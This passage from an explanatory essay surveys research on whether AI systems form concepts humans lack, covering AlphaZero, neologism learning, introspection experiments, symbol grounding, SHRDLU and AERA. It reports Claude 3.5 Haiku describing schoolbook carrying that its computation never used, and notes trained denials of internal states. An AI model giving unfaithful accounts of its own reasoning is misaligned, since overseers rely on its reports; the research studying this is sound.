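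Grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. In the first phase, each looked for the best move in a set of puzzles. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or explained anything in words. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts and saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all.

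All four improved after the lesson, three of them from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to make the natural move of developing a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The detour takes an extra move, but the advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker. White can later give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and bishop worth 6, and gain a lasting advantage. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

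Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The grandmaster was surprised that AlphaZero combined the two, and by when it did so. Schut and colleagues suspect that this is typical. Human players learn rules of thumb about which ideas matter in which positions, such as getting the king to safety early. AlphaZero never learned those rules, so it uses similar ideas in positions where people wouldn't think of them. If they are right, many of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are made up of familiar ideas but apply in different positions than people would expect.

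The study is small, and Schut and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. They note that the lesson may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, although players at this level do that anyway. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions, like the one used for the AI pupils, would have helped to settle the question. The scoring may also have missed some learning. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

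The filtering matters even more for premise 3. The researchers discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another version of AlphaZero, so the grandmasters' results can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Many of the discarded concepts may have been familiar or useless, but others may have been important and very hard to teach. Kim (2023), one of the researchers, said in the talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that even the remaining concepts included some that no expert learned.

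Such a concept may also be less general than it looks in familiar positions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues examined only standard chess. The paper studied a different network, which plays standard chess at about grandmaster level but is closer to an amateur at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces.

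Nobody can yet say exactly what the concepts are. The method produces a list of numbers and some examples, but no written description. Schut and colleagues offer rough summaries and warn that these may not capture the whole concept. Such partial understanding is useful to a chess player, who only needs to find the right move. A designer who wants to predict or limit an AI's behaviour probably also needs to know where the concept stops applying, which the grandmasters didn't learn.

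Asking a language model to supply the words doesn't solve the problem yet. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked eight models to explain why Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, prefers one move to another. Each explanation had to be a short program that detects some feature of a position. The model saw four positions that followed from the good move and four from the worse one. The researchers then tested the program on 24 new positions. Eight came from lines that began with the good move but threw away the advantage later, so they looked much like the good positions. The score was the program's lowest accuracy on any of the three types of position.

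Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2%. Their explanations were often about superficial details, such as which square a bishop stood on. Press and Golubev then had each model build a library of general chess ideas, test them on 200,000 positions, and choose its explanations from that library. The scores rose to 29.6% and 20.5%. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred those from the new method 59.9% of the time, although the margin of error includes an even split. Press and Golubev note that they measure whether an idea generalises, not whether it matches the engine's own reasoning, so a model could score 100% without finding the concept that Stockfish uses.

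### Inventing new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will have to make up new words for machine concepts that existing words don't fit. One of their examples is move 37, which AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's developers put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. The program may have recognised a general pattern in the position that people still have no name for.

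They argue partly that familiar names bias people. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word would remind them that the unit represents a machine's concept, which overlaps with the human one to an unknown extent. This is a sensible precaution in case the two concepts have different boundaries.

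They also argue that a good word has a useful level of detail. A record of every calculation in a network is exact, but nobody can understand it. A broad statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is easy to understand but too vague to help predict much. Words that survive in human languages tend to fall between these extremes, and people can combine them to express new ideas.

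Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe an unfamiliar concept at length in words they already have, but think this would be too clumsy to be much use. They compare it to having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". A new word does make a concept easier to refer to, but somebody still has to find out what the concept means.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried asking the model. A language model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The researchers added one new word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, and trained only that word's embedding. The training examples were questions that ended with a request for an answer of the kind named by the new word, paired with answers that all had something in common, such as being a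 single sentence long. Training continued until the word made the model produce answers like those.

Next, they asked the model what the word meant. It had never seen a definition, so it could easily have made one up. To check, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's description and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2, so a word or description scores 100% if it brings the average down to 1.2.

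| What the training answers had in common | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions, which a larger model summarised from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, did surprisingly well. The most informative failure was the description of the word that made Gemma say "like" more often. The word worked perfectly as an instruction, but its description closed only 32% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma used "like" a lot when answering the questions instead of explaining the word's meaning. So a model can use a concept reliably without being able to describe it.

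A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description either. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters and to include misspellings. It scored 127%, so it made the answers even more wrong than the training examples did. Plug-in evaluation compares one measured effect, and two quite different instructions can have the same effect.

The single-word synonyms were much weaker. Each new embedding started as a copy of an ordinary word, and some of the synonyms seem to reflect that word instead of what the embedding learned. The embedding for wrong answers started as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The embedding for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Some of the odd synonyms do work, though. For example, asking Gemma for an "identical"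 answer closes 57% of the gap towards short ones.

One strange example is the word "lack". In an early experiment, Gemma gave it as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. The researchers thought this was a mistake until they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" and the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. In this case, at least two models give an ordinary English word a meaning that their human users don't know about.

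People had chosen all seven of these concepts in advance, so the experiment mostly tested whether a model can describe something humans already understand. A further experiment came closer to a machine's own concept by training a word on answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer. No person could easily say what such answers have in common. With the new word, Gemma produced such an answer 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt gave it five examples instead. This shows that the word can control Gemma's answers, but not that anyone understands the concept.

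In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, Hewitt says nobody yet knows under what conditions a model can describe what it has learned. The method also doesn't look inside the model, so a new word can reproduce a behaviour without revealing which parts of the network are responsible. It therefore doesn't provide the grounding that the June 2024 proposal calls for.

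### Noticing that a concept is missing

Researchers need examples of a concept to train a new word for it, so they must already suspect that the concept exists. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect a missing concept from the problems it causes among known concepts.

One thought experiment involves a person who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But a traveller who goes underground can get closer to both poles at once. Because the person has no concept of depth, the two concepts they do have seem to contradict each other.

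The test uses the signs of three relationships, and here all three are negative. The distances to the two poles tend to move in opposite directions, and each distance shrinks as depth increases. Since both distances shrink with depth, they should rise and fall together, but they don't. Parisini and colleagues call this conflict *concept frustration*. In a trained model, they look for it between two concepts that people have labelled and an unlabelled direction in the hidden states.

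In 50 simulations of each kind of world, their measure was significantly higher for a round Earth, where depth causes a conflict, than for a flat one, where it doesn't. The measure worked only when the researchers gave more weight to directions that affected the model's decisions; ordinary geometric similarity didn't distinguish the two worlds.

This test could help a designer check whether a list of named concepts is complete. The concern is practical, since even Steerling-8B, a language model built to predict through named concepts, formed others that had no labels. But the flat world shows that the test can miss concepts. Depth is still missing from the list there, and it still matters for finding buried treasure, the task in the simulations. The test isn't designed to find it because depth doesn't make the known concepts contradict each other in that world.

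### Do concepts get stranger as models improve?

Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes a forecast by Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, about how readable networks would become. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views. In this account, very simple models are easy to read, but somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah's evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer until models reached roughly human level, after which the concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien".

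AlphaZero is the only one of these systems that is clearly beyond human level, and it partly fits the forecast. It has concepts that surprised some of the world's best players, but it also has many ordinary human ones. Some of the surprising concepts were close enough to human chess that a grandmaster could learn them from a few examples. In chess, at least, going past human level seems to have added unfamiliar concepts without replacing the familiar ones.

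The other cases fit less well, because their strange concepts appeared in weak systems. The addition network is tiny, and its concept is crisp. Image classifiers had non-robust features in 2019, when changes that no person would notice could still fool them. Under Olah's theory, these features might be the muddled substitutes of a model without enough capacity, and they should then fade as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues, in their paper on vocabulary, expect adversarial examples to persist and the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become superhuman. Deciding between these predictions would require tracking the same kind of concept through increasingly capable models, which none of these experiments does.

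For premise 1, there is good evidence that trained networks rely on some concepts that people don't share. The evidence on how common these concepts are is much weaker, because researchers chose the cases for being surprising or teachable. The cases also leave out the reflective concepts that worry Yudkowsky most, since a position on a circle and a plan to provoke a pawn are both about the task.

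People may also get better at understanding unfamiliar concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a study by Shin and colleagues which found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared. Hubinger thought that readability drops at the end of Olah's curve because the curve assumes an unaided human reader, and that a human with enough AI help might keep up. Press and Golubev's chess experiment suggests that language models in 2026 can give some of that help, but only when researchers first make them test their ideas against many positions.

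## Concepts that refer to the system itself

AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are about chess positions, which are the same for every observer. Yudkowsky expects human and AI concepts to differ most when they depend on the mind of the observer. Testing this prediction requires a way to identify those concepts.

### Which concepts are reflective

In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky uses "reflective" for a concept whose boundary depends on its holder's internals and not only on the environment. One way to test for this is to change the holder while keeping the environment fixed. If the correct answer to whether something counts as an instance of the concept can change, the concept is reflective.

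A ten-page mathematical proof can be easy to understand for a professor but not for a first-year student, while an apple is an apple for both of them. When someone in the thread asked for examples, the reply listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" (a subatomic particle) and "marriage" as not reflective.

Yudkowsky thinks most people can't spot reflective concepts because they mistake them for properties of things in the environment. A textbook's clarity, for example, seems to be a property of the book, like its weight. This mistake does little harm among people with similar minds, who mostly agree about which textbooks are clear.

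One participant objected to the classification of "marriage" because people give different weight to religious, legal and customary definitions. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that two people were never married, while someone else says that they were. But the two speakers are using one word for two concepts. If they agree to talk about legal marriage, public records settle the question for both. By contrast, even if everyone agrees that "easy to understand" means "understood within five minutes", the answer still depends on who is reading. So "marriage" probably isn't reflective, although a person's choice between its definitions may be.

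Human values are harder to classify. Another commenter noted that an observer can describe what a species of animal values, which makes values look like ordinary facts about the world. The reply was that much of what people want for its own sake concerns themselves, such as being happy, being free of pain, and having some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that wants as little blue in the universe as possible has a goal that involves the robot only if it is blue. "A future that I control" refers to a different future for each person who wants it, so it meets the criterion.

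Yudkowsky also counts corrigibility as heavily reflective. In his later comment, Wentworth suggested that this may be true only of Yudkowsky's description of it. Yudkowsky pictures an AI that imagines building a second AI while being prone to errors itself, and asks how the first AI would want the second to behave. That description refers to the AI at every step, but the resulting behaviour might have a simpler description that doesn't mention the AI's view of itself.

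### A mind without effort

Yudkowsky's main example is the concept "easy to understand". An AI might draw its boundary in a different place, but he thinks the AI might also have no such concept, because easiness isn't a property of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort.

A tax form and a crossword can both tire a person because they draw on the same limited attention, so it is useful for people to put such different tasks on one scale from easy to hard. Yudkowsky guesses that a system with, say, seven kinds of method for solving problems might instead sort problems by how well each kind works on them, or simply into those it can predict and those it can't. It could then classify two problems that people would call hard very differently, because a long search solves one and none of its methods solves the other. Such a system could understand its own abilities in detail without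 having a general concept of difficulty. Yudkowsky adds that "easy to understand" is a fairly general idea, so he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had a counterpart to it.

Today's language models only partly fit this description. A standard model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether the next word is obvious or answers a difficult question. But many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and they tend to write more when the problem is harder. The number of tokens they write is somewhat like effort. One participant in the thread similarly suggested that an AI might think about required power or computing threads where a person thinks about willpower. An AI like this could have a scale of difficulty, but it would rank problems differently than a person would, since some questions that a model can answer with very few tokens would take a person a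 week.

The commenter who proposed transparent AI in June 2024 used the same example and expected "easy to understand" to have only a metaphorical meaning for an AI.

### Objections and replies

One commenter argued that reflective concepts can all be restated as facts about the speaker. When Maria says "easy to understand", this can be restated as "easy for Maria to understand", which is a fact about Maria that anybody can study. Someone who met intelligent aliens could learn, without introspection, to predict what the aliens find easy and what they value.

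This seems right, and it fits Wentworth's concession about predicting humans. But the restated concept would exist alongside whatever the AI uses to assess its own work. An AI that checks whether its plan is easy to understand has to apply the version about its human overseers, and it might know that version without applying it. Wentworth thinks such concepts could still be useful for alignment, as long as nobody assumes the AI will care about them.

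Another participant asked whether any two people have the same problem, since their brains differ too. The answer was that human brains share an architecture, so people's reflective concepts should be much closer to each other than to an AI's. The exceptions fit this explanation. Someone with a rare genetic trait that prevents them from experiencing suffering may have quite different concepts related to it, and a person with dissociative identities may have no concept that matches other people's "myself".

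The participant then asked how much difference is too much. Yudkowsky's comment doesn't give a threshold, which is a gap in the argument because people cooperate despite considerable differences. They can also talk through a misunderstanding, and one person can rarely do irreversible damage because of it, whereas a powerful AI might.

Another reason for optimism is that an AI that predicts the world efficiently should represent human values explicitly, because much of what happens depends on what people want. One commenter compared this to predicting the mistakes students will make on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. The commenter also thought, with less confidence, that the AI would represent the values people would come to hold after further thought.

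The same commenter saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to relate to these representations in a way people would like. They hoped that researchers with good interpretability tools could find the representations and use them as a starting point for a safer system.

Wentworth also doubts that the issue matters much for the first uses of powerful AI, which he would like to be in science and engineering. He usually doesn't imagine giving such a system instructions in ordinary language. Using AI this way would reduce the problem, but the system's operators would presumably still want to understand its plans and be able to switch it off.

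### How Claude explains addition

Nobody in the 2024 thread had much evidence about the concepts that real models have of themselves. Researchers have since gathered some evidence on a slightly different question, which is whether the words a language model uses about itself describe anything inside it. The question arises because models are trained on an enormous amount of text in which people describe their own thinking, so they can easily talk about themselves in the same words.

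Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. The model estimates the rough size of the sum and, in parallel, works out the last digit from the fact that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A sum around 92 that ends in 5 has to be 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

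In a summary for general readers, Anthropic suggested that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but has to learn to do the arithmetic without such examples to copy. The two skills can therefore develop separately. Claude's claim to have carried the 1 is easy to understand, but the researchers found no such step in its calculation.

This is a single example from a small model, but other language models also add numbers in ways that people don't. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition mechanism that uses circular representations of numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. People's accounts of themselves aren't always reliable either. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites psychological research going back to 1977 which found that people often make up explanations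 for their own behaviour.

The false explanation is harmless here because the answer is correct. It would matter more if someone asked a model why it had recommended a medical treatment. A fluent explanation in familiar terms could describe how a doctor would have decided and leave out what influenced the model.

### Injecting a thought

The addition example shows that a model's self-description can be unconnected to its workings, but not that it always is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested for a connection by changing a model's hidden states and asking the model whether it noticed.

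To represent a concept such as bread as a list of numbers, he first asked the model to tell him about bread and recorded its hidden state just before it replied. He then made the same request with 100 other words in place of bread and subtracted the average of those hidden states, which left the part specific to bread. Adding this list to the model's hidden states at one layer is called *concept injection*.

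Next, Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before or while naming the concept. If it named the concept first, it could have inferred the injection from an out-of-place word, such as "bread", in its own text.

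Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one in 100 trials. Lindsey also ran several controls:

- **A tendency to say yes.** The injection might just make the model more agreeable. Lindsey made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and the model didn't say yes more often.
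- **A wish to mention the concept.** The model might claim to detect a thought because this gives it an excuse to talk about bread. Lindsey therefore invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.
- **Meaningless injections.** Random lists of numbers had to be larger before the model noticed them at all, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

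The explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injection. He also warns that a model that correctly reports an injected thought may invent details about it, such as that it feels "overly intense".

Lindsey also tested the concept of having meant to say something. He filled in the model's reply to a sentence with a single unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the earlier sentence, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the concept later, during the question, had no similar effect, so the answer depended partly on the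 model's earlier hidden states. In that respect, the model's reports of what it meant to say are better connected to its workings than its report that it "carried the 1".

### Disputes about what the models notice

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment in two models whose weights are public, Google's Gemma3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. With several versions of the prompt, they found moderate detection rates and no false reports. This ability to detect injections depended on the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injected thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and about 42% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected.

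OLMo-3.1-32B's developers released copies of the model from each stage of training. The ability appeared at the stage where the model learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other, regardless of which subjects the pairs covered. This suggests that the ability is a by-product of training a model to be a good assistant.

Macar and colleagues then looked for the mechanism and found parts of Gemma, which they call gates, that push its answer towards "no" by default. An injection activates many other parts, which suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "yes". When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

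They also checked whether some injections simply push the model towards "yes". If detection depended on a push in one direction, an injection and its exact opposite could not both trigger it, but both did for about 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts they tested. A general bias towards "yes" may contribute, but it can't explain the whole effect.

The default "no" is a problem for anyone relying on these reports. Macar and colleagues suspected that training teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that controls refusals. Detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial that anything unusual is going on inside it may therefore reflect its training more than its internal state.

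The wording of the prompt can have a similarly large effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept into Qwen-32B, another Alibaba model, only during an earlier part of the conversation. According to Macar and colleagues, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work. But in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, 2026), similar information reduced Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

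Singh and colleagues make a more basic criticism. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's internal state is unusual only on the trials with an injection, so a model that can tell only that something is odd would score the same as one that recognises an injection. To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the hidden states alone but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

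Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both detected real injections, but they often reported these prompts as injected thoughts too. Because the models could choose only between an injection and nothing, Singh and colleagues gave them a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and mostly chose the injection. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma also failed with three options.

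An earlier type of experiment, in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own hidden states, fared worse. The model could learn to predict the groups from examples, but Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could do this equally well from the words alone. When they created groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the larger group.

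They argue that detecting a change is a weaker ability than representing one's own state. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers got too large. It would often be right, but it would have no concept of its own activations. They don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection, and they couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

This criticism is compatible with most of what Macar and colleagues found. Their experiments show that the reports have a real cause inside the model, and Singh and colleagues question whether "injected thought" is the right name for that cause. For the open models, it probably isn't. In those models' reports, the phrase means something broader, perhaps "this situation is odd", which covers strange prompts as well as altered hidden states. The boundary of a concept about the model itself has shifted, and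 a test that included only injections and ordinary trials would not reveal this.

Researchers might get more accurate reports by training models to describe their own computation, as MIT CSAIL proposes. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about the concepts a model would form about itself if it didn't have human words for them, and none of these experiments tests that. The hundreds of thousands of parts of Gemma that respond to injections offer a small clue. Some relate to the injected concept, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and changes of subject in informal writing. Removing the most important ones made only a modest difference to detection, because each contributes little. If this is how a model represents the fact that something is wrong with it, a designer could observe every part and still struggle to say what the concept is.

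## Grounding concepts in the system's own internals

The parts of Gemma that respond to an injected thought are hard to name, partly because training produced them and no engineer gave them a role. Premise 2 of the June 2024 argument is that engineers could avoid this problem by building an AI that learns a concept only by linking it to a part of itself that its designer can observe. The commenter calls this link grounding, a term from an older debate about how the symbols in a computer program can have meaning.

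### Symbols defined by other symbols

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Someone who looks up a word finds more Chinese words, looks those up too, and never reaches anything they understand. A person who already speaks another language might eventually learn Chinese this way, as codebreakers work out an ancient script, but Harnad thinks a person with no first language never could.

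A program that only manipulates symbols can follow rules for combining HORSE and STRIPES, but those rules depend only on the symbols' shapes and would work equally well if the programmer renamed both symbols. Any meaning the symbols have comes from the people who read them. The *symbol grounding problem* is how to give symbols a meaning that doesn't depend on a human reader.

Harnad's answer is to connect the simplest symbols to the senses. A system would store copies of the patterns that objects make on its sensors, which would let it judge how alike two horses look. It would also learn which features separate horses from everything it might confuse with them, and "horse" would be the name for whatever has those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are connected to the senses this way, "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes. Someone who had never seen a zebra could use that definition to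 recognise one, so the new word is grounded through the old ones.

Grounding in internals links a symbol to the system's own state instead of to data from its sensors. Suppose a program has a variable named BUSY. If the name is only a label the programmer chose, the program would run the same under any other name. Grounding in the senses might link BUSY to camera images of crowded streets, while grounding in internals might link it to having more than ten tasks in the program's own queue. A designer could check the second link by adding an eleventh task.

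Harnad and the commenter want grounding for different reasons. Harnad wants to explain how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them. He adds that grounding matters for modelling minds, but that an AI that performed well enough without it wouldn't need it. The commenter wants the designer to be able to read the concepts, which Harnad's scheme doesn't guarantee. Harnad suggests using a neural network to learn which features identify a horse, so a well-grounded "horse" could rest on features that nobody can describe.

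Premise 2 also needs a strict reading. The designer of an ordinary neural network can already print out its hidden states, so the proposal adds something only if the designer knows what a part of the system does before the system attaches a concept to it.

### From "saying words" to "hard to say"

The commenter gives one example, a language-based AI that links saying words to its own output procedure. The comment doesn't explain how the AI would learn this, but a plausible version has four steps:

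1. The designer writes the procedure that outputs words, and makes it leave a record each time it runs.
2. The AI meets the word "say" in some situations where it has just said something and in others where it hasn't.
3. The AI searches its records for whatever distinguishes the two, and stores that as the meaning of "say".
4. The designer follows the link from "say" to a procedure they wrote and already understand.

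An invented program can illustrate this. It types replies to a user and expresses each idea by running a procedure called OUTPUT. OUTPUT goes through a list of suitable words, discards any the program has used recently, and types the first one left. Each run adds a line to a log.

To teach "say", a trainer types remarks such as "you said *river*" and "you didn't say *river*". The program may explain the difference only by conditions on its log. Sometimes the user typed "river", sometimes OUTPUT considered the word and discarded it, and sometimes OUTPUT typed it. The trainer's "you said" follows only the last of these, so the program stores this definition:

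*say(word)*: the log has a line in which OUTPUT typed that word.

The trainer then calls any word that took more than 20 milliseconds "hard to say", and the program has to use the rest of the log to predict which words these are. OUTPUT takes 2 milliseconds to type a word, plus 3 for each word it discards first. If the program is clearing its memory at the time, that adds another 30.

| Word typed | Words discarded first | Clearing memory? | Time (ms) | Hard to say? |
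|---|---|---|---|---|
| otorhinolaryngologist | 0 | No | 2 | No |
| river | 3 | No | 11 | No |
| nice | 9 | No | 29 | Yes |
| cat | 0 | No | 2 | No |
| cat | 0 | Yes | 32 | Yes |

With enough lines like these, the program would arrive at this definition:

*hard to say(word)*: OUTPUT discards more than six words before typing it, or the program is clearing its memory.

No human has this concept. People find "otorhinolaryngologist" hard to say and "cat" easy, but the program can classify "cat" as hard one minute and easy the next. A user who saw only its replies would think it erratic. The designer can see from the definition that the concept combines two unrelated causes of delay, and can check this by switching off the memory clearing. They could also add a control, such as having the program display a message that it is busy when that is the real reason for the delay.

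The concept is also reflective in Yudkowsky's sense, because the same word in the same conversation might not be hard to say if the system ran on a faster computer.

The example makes premise 3 look easy to satisfy because the designer chose every column of the log. A designer who hadn't thought to record memory clearing would have got a worse concept, or none. The program also learns almost nothing about the world, so it is a poor guide to whether the method could produce a useful AI, though two real systems did more than this program.

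### SHRDLU's record of its goals

SHRDLU was an early program that held typed conversations about a simulated robot arm and some toy blocks. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, by SHRDLU's creator, Winograd (1973), describes how the program answered questions about its own actions.

Suppose SHRDLU's arm was holding block B2 when the user asked it to grasp block B1. Grasping B1 required getting rid of B2, which required putting B2 on the table, which required moving the hand. SHRDLU recorded these goals and which goal had led to which. If the user asked why it had put B2 on the table, SHRDLU went one step up the record and answered that it did so to get rid of B2. If the user asked why it had done that, it went up another step and answered that it did so to grasp B1. For "how" questions, it went down the record instead.

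In Winograd's sample conversation, the user asks "why" five times in a row about a pyramid that SHRDLU had moved. SHRDLU's answers are, in order, to get rid of the pyramid, to clear the cube beneath it, to move that cube, to build the stack the user had requested, and "because you asked me to". When the user asks why it dropped a block that it had never dropped, SHRDLU finds no such event in its record and replies that it can't explain a non-existent event. Claude's claim to have carried the 1 was not checked against a comparable record.

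Users could also add concepts to SHRDLU. One user defined a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU reported that there were no steeples on the table, then built one on request. The new concept got its meaning from concepts that already had meaning, as in Harnad's zebra example.

The record covered SHRDLU's goals but not the procedures that produced them. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, SHRDLU said it didn't know. There was no example on the table, and SHRDLU couldn't examine its own programs, even though they determined what it could do.

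More importantly for premise 2, Winograd wrote the goals and procedures himself, and SHRDLU learned only the facts and definitions that users typed in. Affine Layer, a website that has run SHRDLU's conversation on modern systems, cites an interview with Winograd when it observes that researchers would make "a cool but fragile demo". SHRDLU shows that a program can accurately answer questions about itself from a record of its own steps, but it provides little evidence about concepts that a system forms for itself.

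### AERA's traces of its own operation

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, comes closer to the proposal because it learns new rules from experience, including records of its own operation. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes the design and a prototype called S1.

AERA starts with a little knowledge from its designers and adds many small rules, each of which links two patterns. For example, a rule might link the movement of a hand holding a cube to the movement of the cube. AERA can use this rule to predict where the cube will go when the hand moves, or use it in reverse to suggest moving the hand when the goal is to move the cube.

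Every time a rule makes a prediction, AERA stores a record of the rule, the event that triggered it and the prediction. It also records whether the prediction came true and how far its processing has fallen behind schedule. These records enter its memory in the same format as data from its sensors, so the mechanism that finds patterns in the world can also look for patterns in AERA's own behaviour. The toy program's "hard to say" would be a pattern of this kind.

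In the simpler of two experiments, S1 watched two of its developers talk to each other through animated figures on a screen. One asked the other to pick up coloured cubes and spheres and put them in particular places. S1 observed about 17 turns over roughly two and a half minutes. It then took over either role, and Nivel and colleagues found no errors in the recorded sessions. S1 learned this quickly, but it already had commands such as grabbing and pointing, categories such as colour and speaker's role, and a fixed set of sentence fragments.

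S1 learned the word "it", as in "take the blue cube and put it there". Nivel and colleagues report that S1 came to use "it" for the object with the highest priority in its own processing, meaning the target of its most valuable current goals. This was normally the object someone had just picked up, because putting it in the right place would earn the reward.

This seems to be a real case of a system grounding a concept partly in its own internals. People would define "it" by what the speaker has just mentioned, whereas S1's definition depends on how S1 schedules its work. The two definitions agreed in the experiment, but they might disagree if a speaker mentioned one object while another mattered more to S1's goals. A designer who knew how S1 set its priorities could predict this disagreement, which is the kind of reading the commenter hopes for.

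The more ambitious part of AERA's design is a set of functions that let it model its own operation in order to control itself. Nivel and colleagues had built these functions, but S1 didn't use them, so the experiment provides no evidence that AERA can learn useful concepts that are entirely about itself.

AERA also has a control of the sort the commenter mentions. It can rewrite much of itself, but its designers excluded the part that manages its motivations, because changing that might let it escape their constraints. Another planned feature could make AERA less readable. Nivel and colleagues suggest that it could identify sequences of rules it often uses and replace them with machine code, which would run faster but be more rigid. The designer could still observe the code, but would probably lose the step-by-step records that made the original rules easy to follow.

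### Language models that explain their own computations

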